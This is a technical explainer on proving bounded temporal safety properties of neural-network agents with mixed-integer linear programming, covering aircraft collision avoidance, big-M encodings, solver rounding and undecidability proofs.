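# Verifying agents with neural perception against bounded temporal properties by mixed-integer linear programming

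## Proving what an agent with a neural network will do over time

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to conventional software, and since about 2017 researchers have extended it to agents that use a neural network to perceive or decide, such as a program that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The agent's actions change its environment, which determines what the agent observes next, so the two form a closed-loop system. Verification is meant to show whether that system can reach a state it should avoid.

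One line of work, much of it from a group at Imperial College London, determines exactly whether an agent can violate a requirement, but only within a fixed number of time steps, k. If the network, the environment and the requirement all consist of linear pieces, the search for a violation becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over real and whole-number variables. A standard solver then either finds a violation or proves there is none. The main test case has been aircraft collision avoidance.

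### One output and many steps

Each simulation follows a single starting state, but even a narrow range of altitudes, such as 129 to 133 feet, contains infinitely many starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulation therefore cannot guarantee that a network will behave correctly in every encounter.

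Sampling can easily miss an action that a network could choose. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied the "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock between two hills to reach the top. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 341,523 small cells and looked for every action that the network could choose in each. With 100 random points per cell, they found 344,126 combinations of cell and action. A verification tool that covers whole cells found 344,127. One omission would not matter for most purposes, but a proof needs the complete list because the missing action might be the dangerous one.

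Tools of that kind verify a single run of the network. They prove a statement about every output it can produce from a given region of inputs. Researchers had used one such tool on prototype collision-avoidance networks to prove, for example, that the advice is a strong right turn when the other aircraft approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks because they do not guarantee safety over time.

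A network's outputs can each be sensible and still form a bad sequence. In one case, a pilot may respond up to three seconds late. The pilot's aircraft is slightly below another, so the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following older advice and climbs past the other aircraft. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to act on the outdated advice to descend. Each advisory suits the positions of the two aircraft when it is issued, but the cycle can continue until they nearly collide. A rule against reversing the advice more than once removed the problem, which checking each output in isolation would not have revealed.

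Researchers now run separate competitions for verifying neural networks on their own (VNN-COMP) and for verifying closed-loop systems that contain them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed-loop competition, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmark problems.

### Linear pieces and branching paths

The networks in question are ReLU networks. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces anything negative with zero:

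x_i = max(0, W_i x_(i−1) + b_i)

The output layer omits the last operation. A hidden unit is either off, with output zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is a single linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise-linear, meaning that its inputs fall into finitely many regions and the network is linear on each. A network with 100 hidden units has 2^100 conceivable on-off patterns, about 10^30, which is too many to check one at a time, although most of them may never occur.

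MILP offers a compact way to describe them all. Linear constraints alone cannot express a choice between two separate values. If x = 3 and x = 5 both satisfy the constraints, so does x = 4. Adding whole-number variables removes this limitation. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two binary variables, each 0 or 1, that must sum to 1. x must be 3 if the first variable is 1 and 5 if the second is 1, so no other value is possible. Similarly, a binary variable for each hidden unit in a network can record whether the unit is on or off.

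The solver only has to determine whether any assignment of values satisfies every constraint (feasibility), not which assignment is best. The constraints describe the permitted starting states, the network and the environment's response at each of the k steps, and the negation of the requirement. An assignment that satisfies them all therefore describes a violation, including its starting state and every later state. If none exists, the requirement holds for all the permitted starting states, however many there are. MILP feasibility is NP-complete, and in practice the time to solve a program can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

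The same action may also have more than one possible outcome in an environment. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) models this with a function that returns a set of possible next states. A path is one sequence of states that the system could follow. If any state and action can lead to at most b next states, where b is called the branching factor, a single starting state has up to b^k paths of k steps. With a branching factor of three, there are up to 59,049 paths of ten steps.

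A requirement therefore has to specify which paths it covers. "On all paths the aircraft is safe after k steps" means that it is safe at that point whatever the environment does, so a single path on which it is unsafe after k steps refutes the requirement. "On some path the aircraft is safe after k steps" means only that a safe outcome is possible. Refuting it requires a starting state from which every path leaves the aircraft unsafe after k steps. In the bounded logics used in this field, the two requirements are written with AX and EX.

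### VerticalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS as an open research system, which several later works have used, including *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They modelled it loosely on the vertical logic of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up their decisions in a very large table of scores. Certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so neural networks are an attractive compressed substitute for the table. In the December 2019 version of VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer reduced a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes of networks. The networks gave the correct advisory 94.9% of the time, so confidence in the table does not automatically carry over to the other 5.1% of cases.

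The system advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, about another, the intruder, which flies level. Four quantities make up the state:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet, negative when the intruder is below;
- ḣ, the ownship's climb rate, negative in a descent;
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation;
- the previous advisory.

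There are nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, which helps the system keep its advice consistent. In the version the MILP papers first used, each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Every second, the network for the previous advisory takes h, ḣ and τ as inputs and produces nine scores, and the system gives the pilot the advisory with the highest score.

The pilot then accelerates until the climb rate complies with the advice, and afterwards holds that rate. The advisory fixes a range of accelerations, within which the pilot chooses freely (g is 32.2 ft/s²):

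| Advisory | Meaning | Climb rate that complies (ft/s) | Acceleration until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of Conflict | no requirement | any from −g/8 to g/8 |
| DNC | Do Not Climb | 0 or less | −g/3 to −g/4 |
| DND | Do Not Descend | 0 or more | g/4 to g/3 |
| DES1500 | Descend at 1500 ft/min or faster | −25 or less | −g/3 to −g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1500 ft/min or faster | 25 or more | g/4 to g/3 |
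| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1500 ft/min | −25 or less | −g/3 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1500 ft/min | 25 or more | g/3 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 2500 ft/min | −41.7 or less | −g/3 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 2500 ft/min | 41.7 or more | g/3 |

With a for the chosen acceleration, and ḣ in feet per second, the state one second later is:

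h′ = h − ḣ − a/2

ḣ′ = ḣ + a

τ′ = τ − 1

The new advisory replaces the previous one. All of this, including choosing the highest score, is piecewise-linear, so a MILP can encode it.

Julian and Kochenderfer state the advisories in feet per minute, but Akintunde and colleagues write "1500 ft/s", and Sasaki and colleagues repeat it in the 2026 benchmark. The correct figure is 25 ft/s, since 1500 ft/s is faster than sound and a pilot accelerating at g/3 from level flight would need more than two minutes to reach it. The climb rates in the experiments, however, are in feet per second. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a model of the same benchmark for an open-source verification package, multiplies them by 60 before comparing them with the advisories.

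A violation that Akintunde and colleagues found confirms the reading. The intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at 22.5 ft/s, and τ is 25. The advice is CL1500 at each of the next three seconds. The table follows two pilots from h = −129, assuming both receive the same advice. One accelerates at g/4, the weakest permitted rate, and the other at 7g/24, the middle of the range.

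| Second | h at g/4 (ft) | ḣ at g/4 (ft/s) | h at 7g/24 (ft) | ḣ at 7g/24 (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.00 | −22.50 | −129.00 | −22.50 |
| 1 | −110.53 | −14.45 | −111.20 | −13.11 |
| 2 | −100.10 | −6.40 | −102.78 | −3.72 |
| 3 | −97.73 | 1.65 | −103.76 | 5.68 |

The slower pilot comes within 100 feet and the other does not. Sasaki and colleagues report the same result over ten steps. From this descent rate, the ownship stays clear if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, but may not if the pilot takes the least favourable one. The ownship therefore stays clear on some path but not on all paths.

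Julian and Kochenderfer define a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally, so coming within 100 feet vertically is not enough on its own. At the third second of the example, τ is still 22, and the ownship has time to move away. The requirement in the MILP experiments ignores horizontal separation and requires only that h be above 100 or below −100 at the step in question. This is stricter than avoiding a near collision, so a violation is best read as a warning.

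Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot choose any acceleration in the permitted range. The MILP method needs a finite branching factor, so Akintunde and colleagues also simplify the pilot's choices, replacing each range with three evenly spaced values. For CL1500 these are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. A proof then covers only pilots who keep to those values. For a fixed series of advisories, the extremes cover every acceleration between them, but a slightly different altitude can change the next advisory, and then they may not.

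### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if a property holds whenever the method returns that it does. It is complete if it settles every case, given enough time.

Many methods are sound but not complete because they use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because that state may not be reachable. For the mountain car, Julian and Kochenderfer could prove in this way that the car reaches its goal despite disturbances of up to 0.25 in its control input. In simulations from 10,000 random starting points, with the disturbance always opposing the car, it reached the goal at every disturbance level below 0.5. For disturbances between 0.25 and 0.5, neither the method nor the simulations establish whether the car always reaches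 its goal.

The MILP method is sound and complete for bounded properties. Akintunde and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns "false" exactly when the property fails. It is harder to guarantee both soundness and completeness without a time limit. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) describe their bounded method as sound and complete, but their unbounded method only as sound.

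Other papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. Julian and Kochenderfer call random sampling "not complete" because it missed an action. By the definitions above, that is a failure of soundness, since a missed action can lead to a false proof. Sasaki and colleagues say simulations "are not sound" because they can raise false alarms, which is why one tool rechecks a simulated violation by a rigorous method before reporting it.

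Even a sound and complete algorithm gives a guarantee only about the model, and that guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. Gurobi, the solver that Akintunde and colleagues used, works with rounded numbers and by default accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most one millionth.

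## The first encodings of a network and its surroundings, 2017 and 2018

Encoding one hidden unit of a ReLU network takes four linear constraints and one binary variable. Let z be the unit's input and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The binary variable δ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·δ

y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

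If δ is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z. If δ is 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. In each case the remaining upper limit is too loose to matter. This use of large constants to switch constraints off is called the big-M method. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) uses one "sufficiently large" constant M in place of both u and −l, and uses 0 rather than 1 for "on".

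Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 3, and two hidden units. Their inputs are z₁ = x − 1 and z₂ = x + 2, and the network's output is r = y₂ − 2y₁. The output must never fall below 0.5.

The first unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, so l = −2 and u = 2. The table shows what the four constraints allow at two values of x. In both cases the wrong value of δ leaves no possible output.

| x | z₁ | δ | Limits on y₁ | Outcome |
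|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | at least 0, at most 0 | y₁ = 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | at least 0, at most −1 | impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | at least 1, at most 0 | impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | at least 1, at most 1 | y₁ = 1 |

The second unit's input ranges from 1 to 5, so the unit is always on. The equation y₂ = x + 2 describes it without a binary variable. The output r is x + 2 when x is at most 1, and 4 − x when x is greater than 1. It stays between 1 and 3, so the requirement holds.

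### Why the bounds matter

A MILP solver uses a method called branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of 0s and 1s. It first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process in each case.

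In the example, adding the last two constraints on the first unit gives 2y₁ ≤ x + 1, whatever the value of δ. Then r ≥ (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, so the relaxed program already rules out a violation. If we replace both bounds by M = 100, the same sum gives only 2y₁ ≤ x + 99, and r could be as low as −97, so the solver has to branch. Branching on one unit takes little computation, but the number of branches can multiply with each additional unit.

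Bound propagation computes the bounds by carrying the limits on the inputs forward through the network. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each term separately. For r = y₂ − 2y₁, with y₁ between 0 and 2 and y₂ between 1 and 5, it gives a range from −3 to 5, although the true range is 1 to 3. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same x, and this looseness grows from layer to layer.

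Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect on networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They asked whether a small change to an image could alter its classification. One question, for a network with 100 hidden units, took 478 seconds with M = 10,000 throughout and 187 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic. It took 35 seconds when they computed tighter bounds by solving small MILPs over two layers at a time and told the solver to branch on early layers first. But interval bounds slowed another question from 517 to 764 seconds, and some questions that had taken less than a second took minutes with the tighter bounds and branching order.

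Bounds also depend on the size of the input region being verified. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most units were always on or always off near the given image. On a smaller digit classifier, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of those near the given one, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. A narrow set of starting states should similarly speed up verification of an agent.

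Solvers also accept indicator constraints, which state the two cases directly: if δ = 1 then y = z and z ≥ 0, and if δ = 0 then y = 0 and z ≤ 0. In their 2021 paper, Akintunde and colleagues describe these as "syntactic sugar" for big-M constraints, since the user does not have to supply M. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but a solver may treat them differently. Gurobi's solver manual, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, recommends indicator constraints as a possibly more accurate alternative when no small M can be found, though the solver often takes longer to run.

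### Parallel work on single networks

Several groups developed exact methods for single networks in 2017, apparently independently. The earliest of these papers, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, February 2017), extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, instead of using MILP. Its algorithm lets a unit temporarily violate y = max(0, z) and then repairs the violation. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs of the same unit, and many units never need a split.

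Julian and Kochenderfer, who later built VerticalCAS, co-wrote the paper, which tested Reluplex on a related set of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Reluplex solved eight simple queries about two of these networks in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three of them in a second each and did not solve the other five within four hours.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the question itself is NP-complete: given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, can any input satisfy them all? No encoding can therefore avoid exponential worst cases unless P = NP. The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute this clause:

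1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part of it is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal n.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the proof also has to keep them at or near 0 and 1. The published construction does not do this. For a small number ε, it requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 also meets this requirement because it gives 0. The theorem still holds, because the constraint x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 can be used instead. Its left side equals x when x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x when x > 0.5, so only 0 and 1 satisfy it.

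Lomuscio and Maganti published their MILP encoding in June and proved that a set of outputs is reachable exactly when the program is feasible. They tested it on a controller with 48 hidden units that balances a pole on a moving cart. In under a second, Gurobi found a state near the left end of the track in which the controller did not prefer pushing right by the required margin. They also disputed the poor results reported for linear programming in *Reluplex*. They reported that their own encoding handled more than 500 ReLUs, but they could not compare the results directly because Katz and colleagues had not released all their data.

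A later comparison on 81 properties of single networks, with a limit of two hours each, produced no clear winner. An independent implementation of the 2017 MILP method proved 69% of the properties, a successor of Lomuscio and Maganti's tool proved 63%, and Reluplex proved 53%. All the properties were true by construction, so the comparison did not measure how quickly each tool finds violations.

### Joining the agent to its environment

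All these methods analyse a single run of a network. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) extended the MILP method to closed-loop systems. The agent has no memory and observes the whole state of the environment. Each action has exactly one outcome; later work covered environments where an action can have several.

The encoding has one set of constraints for the network and another for the environment's response. It makes k copies of both with fresh variables and joins them in a chain, so that the state output by the first copy of the environment is the input to the second copy of the network, and so on. Constraints on the first and last states complete the program, which is feasible exactly when some permitted starting state leads to an unwanted state after k steps. One can check every step up to k by solving a separate program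 for each. With one more copy of the network at the end, the program can check whether the agent can choose a particular action after k steps. Both problems remain NP-complete.

The group implemented the method in an open-source tool, NSVerify, and tested it on a pendulum that an agent must bring upright and keep there. The state consists of the angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity θ̇. The agent chooses a torque a between −2 and 2. With the constants filled in, the state a twentieth of a second later is:

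θ̇′ = θ̇ + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a

θ′ = θ + 0.05 θ̇′

Akintunde and colleagues started the pendulum at up to π/64 to the right of vertical, possibly still moving to the right, and asked whether it could be further right than a given threshold after k steps. They tried four thresholds between π/500 and π/70. The program had about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables per step, and 246 of those variables were binary.

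| Steps | Constraints | Binary variables | Time to solve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,214 | 246 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2,428 | 492 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| 4 | 4,856 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| 6 | 7,284 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 |
| 8 | 9,712 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 |

The program for eight steps, which cover only 0.4 seconds of motion, is eight times as large as the program for one step but took more than a thousand times as long to solve.

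Some of this computation may be avoidable. NSVerify used one large M throughout, and the chain of copies behaves like a single very deep network, where loose bounds are especially harmful. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied this effect on a linear system with four state variables. They trained 100 controllers, each with six layers of ten units, and computed how far the system could move in a random direction within four steps. The table compares three ways of computing the bounds. The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved within an hour.

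| Source of the bounds | Time to compute bounds (s) | Time to solve (s) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| Linear programs (tightest version) | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Exact bounds from MILPs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

Computing bounds with linear programs gave the lowest total time for a single question. Exact bounds are worth the extra computing time mainly when they are reused for several questions. The exact bounds shrank from step to step, as the true range of states should when a controller steers a system towards its target, while all the others grew exponentially.

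### Approximating the environment

The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which is not piecewise-linear. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained small ReLU networks to approximate sine and cosine, and encoded those networks in the same way as the agent. A large enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the proof is about the approximate pendulum, and it carries over to the real equations only with a bound on the largest error anywhere in the region. Akintunde and colleagues leave the choice of error measure open. One measure they suggest, the average error on a sample of points, does not provide such a bound.

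The errors also compound, because each step starts from the slightly wrong state that the previous step produced. If the approximation adds an error of at most e per step, and one step of the system magnifies an existing difference by at most a factor L, the total error after k steps is at most:

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

If L is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with k. The effect is already visible in a two-step run that NSVerify produced from θ = 0.049. The last column gives the results of the exact equations for the same torques.

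| Step | Torque | θ̇ from NSVerify | θ̇ from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 1 | −1.54 | −0.075 | −0.079 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.176 | −0.185 |

The gap grows from 0.004 to 0.009. Rounding in the printed figures can explain at most about half of either gap, so the rest probably comes from the approximate sine. After two steps the angle is off by only about 0.001, but the smallest threshold in the experiment was 0.006.

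A violation is easier to trust than a proof here, because anyone can check it with the exact equations. In one test, NSVerify found a state in which the pendulum leans slightly left (θ = −0.049) and is moving further left at 0.165, and the agent applies almost no torque. The reported velocity one step later is −0.200, and the exact equations give −0.204, which confirms that the agent lets the pendulum speed up. (The starting angle lies outside the range that Akintunde and colleagues state for this test, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.) NSVerify proved that the corresponding failure cannot occur on the right, which suggests that the agent had learned to treat the two sides differently.

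VerticalCAS avoids this source of error, since its equations of motion are already piecewise-linear.

### Searching for a fixed point

Checking only k steps does not show what happens afterwards. Akintunde and colleagues partly address this by considering the set of all states that the system can reach in at most k steps. If allowing one more step adds no states to this set, k is a fixed point. No later step can add states either, so checking the first k steps is enough to cover all later ones.

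The search for a fixed point may never end. Suppose the state is a single number that halves at every step. If it can start anywhere between 0 and 1, the system can reach every number from 0 to one half after one step, and later steps add nothing new. If it starts at exactly 1, every step produces a new number, so there is no fixed point even though the system never leaves the range from 0 to 1. The procedure is therefore sound but not complete, and no complete procedure exists, because the question is undecidable without a time limit. NSVerify did not include the search.

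### Rounding and tolerances

Big-M constraints are especially sensitive to a solver's tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a binary variable's value if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1.

Suppose we encode the first unit of the earlier example with M = 1,000,000 instead of 2. At x = 0 the unit should be off, with y₁ = 0 and r = 2. But the solver may set δ to 0.0000099999, which counts as 0, and the constraint y₁ ≤ M·δ then allows y₁ to be almost 10. The output r could then be almost −18, which would appear to violate the requirement that r is at least 0.5. With the correct bound of 2, the same δ allows y₁ to be at most 0.00002. In a similar example in the manual, reducing M from a million to a thousand reduces the error from about 10 to 0.01. This kind of error is common, and is called "trickle flow" in Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, the page on a setting meant to reduce it.

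A leak of this kind admits states that the real system cannot reach, so by itself it causes false alarms. Running the network from the reported starting state exposes them. An error in the other direction is more serious. If rounding leads the solver to report that a feasible program is infeasible, the result is a false proof, with no reported state to check. In an extreme example from the manual, Gurobi solved a test problem correctly but reported it as "infeasible or unbounded" after a script had rescaled the problem's variables by factors of up to 100 million.

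In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti added a small non-negative slack term to the constraints for each unit so that rounding would be less likely to hide a real solution. They had the solver minimise the sum of these terms and accepted a solution if the sum was at most one millionth, or one ten-thousandth for networks with binary inputs. Katz and colleagues instead had Reluplex measure its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and recompute its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness".

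The 2018 encoding for closed-loop systems has no slack terms. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can in theory produce invalid results, but say that this is difficult to avoid in any MILP problem and that they did not encounter it in their experiments. The first point is fair, since every method that relies on a floating-point solver has the same weakness. The second is weak evidence, because a false proof looks the same as a correct one unless someone checks it independently.

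Later work showed that the danger is real for single networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient way to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers. Rounding occurs both in the verifier's calculations and in the deployed network, which also runs in floating-point arithmetic and so does not compute exactly the function that the constraints describe. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses both. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still find a significant gap between the soundness of verifiers in theory and in implementation.

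*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) illustrates the second kind of error with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|, and in exact arithmetic its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes falls, because a tiny increase in x can raise the rounded denominator by a larger amount. A proof that relies on the exact function may therefore fail for the program that runs. The same study tested the remedy of verifying the network's program code, rounding included, with general software verification tools. These tools do not scale well to large networks, and practitioners often fall back on exact-arithmetic models or on testing alone.

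## Why the problem is undecidable without a time limit

A question is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case. The best-known undecidable question, the halting problem, is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H could always answer it. A programmer could then write a program that applies H to its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops forever". H would be wrong about this program, so no such algorithm exists.

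In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues proved that reachability is also undecidable for closed-loop systems. For any program, they construct a closed-loop system that reaches a certain state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a system reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem. Verifying safety is no easier, because if the state in the construction is unsafe, proving that the system never reaches it means proving that the program never stops.

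### A tape stored in two numbers

The programs in the proof run on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The machine has a tape divided into cells, which starts at a first cell and continues forever in one direction. Each cell holds 0, 1 or 2, where 0 stands for a blank. The machine also has a head that reads one cell at a time and a finite number of internal states. For each internal state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move one cell, and the next internal state. The machine stops when it enters its halting state.

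The closed-loop system stores all of this in four numbers:

- q, the machine's internal state, numbered so that the halting state comes last;
- L, the tape to the left of the head;
- s, the symbol under the head;
- R, the tape to the right of the head.

L and R hold one cell per decimal digit, starting with the cell nearest the head. If the cells to the right contain 2 and 1 and then only blanks, R is 0.21. Writing ⌊x⌋ for the integer part of x, the update when the machine writes the symbol w and moves right is:

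s′ = ⌊10R⌋

R′ = 10R − ⌊10R⌋

L′ = (L + w) / 10

When the head moves right, multiplying R by ten brings the nearest cell in front of the decimal point, where it becomes the new symbol under the head. Dividing L by ten makes room for the symbol just written. For a move to the left, L and R swap roles.

For example, suppose a machine has internal states 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the halting state. In state 1, when it reads 1, it writes 2, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, when it reads 2, it writes 1, moves left and enters state 3. The table shows each step of its run, starting with a tape that contains 1, 2 and 1.

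| Step | q | L | s | R | Tape (head in bold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | **1** 2 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 **2** 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.11 | **2** 1 1 |

In the first move, 10R is 2.1, so the new symbol is 2 and the new R is 0.1, while L becomes (0 + 2)/10. In the second move, 10L is 2, so the new symbol is 2 and L becomes 0, while R becomes (0.1 + 1)/10. The machine has now halted, and q is greater than 2. The condition q > 2 is a linear inequality, the simplest kind of property that the MILP method handles.

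The theorem is about requirements of the form "on all paths, the condition eventually holds", whereas the full proof, which Akintunde and colleagues published in 2021, uses "on some path". The two are equivalent here because the system has one starting state and every state has exactly one successor, so there is only one path. The problem is also undecidable for environments with several possible outcomes, since they include this case.

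### Computing the integer part without a jump

The proof also has to show that this update is piecewise-linear. The integer part is the difficult step because it jumps at 1 and at 2, while a ReLU network is continuous. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, call the construction incorrect for this reason. Their objection is correct for the claim as published, which is that a ReLU network computes the integer part of every number from 0 up to 3.

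The proof needs much less. No digit is ever greater than 2, so the digits after the first add at most 0.222…, or 2/9. The number 10R therefore always lies in one of three intervals: from 0 to 2/9, from 1 to 11/9, or from 2 to 20/9. Between them are gaps in which no input ever falls, and a continuous function can climb from one whole number to the next inside a gap. Akintunde and colleagues use two hidden layers of two units each. With suitable weights, the network computes:

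y₁ = max(0, 3x − 4) and y₂ = max(0, 3x − 1)

z₁ = max(0, 1 − y₁) and z₂ = max(0, 1 − y₂)

output = 2 − z₁ − z₂

| x | y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11/9 | 0 | 8/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 7/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The output is wrong at x = 3/2, but 3/2 lies in a gap. A sentence in the proof therefore needs correcting, but the objection does not refute the theorem.

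Choosing the right rule is easier because q and s are whole numbers. For example, max(0, 1 − |q − 2|) is 1 when q is 2 and 0 for every other whole number. A flag f like this can switch a value v on or off if v is between 0 and 1, because max(0, v + f − 1) equals v when f is 1 and 0 when f is 0.

In this construction, the environment computes the machine's next configuration, and the agent's network outputs the same constant at every step. Akintunde and colleagues point out that the agent can instead compute the next configuration, which the environment then adopts as its new state. Either the agent or the environment can be linear, but not both, because one of them has to carry out the machine's if-then rules. The difficulty thus comes from repeating a piecewise-linear step without limit, whether a neural network or an ordinary formula computes that step.

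### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries values from one step to the next. A feed-forward network has no such memory, but in a closed loop the environment supplies it, so the agent and environment together behave like a recurrent network. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved that a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) reduced this to about 1,000 units and showed that the simulation takes time proportional to the machine's own running time. Their units are linear between 0 and 1 and constant outside that range.

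Siegelmann and Sontag also needed gaps between the codes of tapes that start with different digits, so they wrote the tape in base 4 and used only the digits 1 and 3. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) explains why ordinary binary does not work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would share one code, and reading the first digit would require a discontinuous function.

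Hyötyniemi (1996), in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave another construction, in which all the units are identical. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), the number of units in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction grows only in proportion to the size of the Turing machine, and a single unit shows whether the machine has halted. It is therefore undecidable whether a network meets a requirement on even one number. Hosseini and colleagues base their proof on these older results and so avoid the integer part. Their agent is a recurrent network, their environment copies the agent's action, and no algorithm can always tell whether the first component of that action will ever exceed a given threshold.

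### Two counters and three numbers

A sufficiently complicated environment makes the problem undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that with a neural-network controller, the problem is undecidable even when the environment only adopts the controller's output as its next state. This holds even with a single starting state and controllers restricted to ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

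Their network simulates a two-counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A two-counter machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold non-negative integers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already 0), or jump to another line if the counter is 0. The last line stops the program. Even with so few instructions, the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable too.

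The network's three inputs are the current line number p and the two counters. Each instruction has its own small subnetwork, with a flag a that is 1 if p is the number of that line and 0 otherwise. Formulas like the following describe an instruction on line n that concerns the counter c:

| Instruction | New line number | New counter |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c | p + a | c + a |
| Subtract 1 from c, unless it is 0 | p + a | max(0, c − a) |
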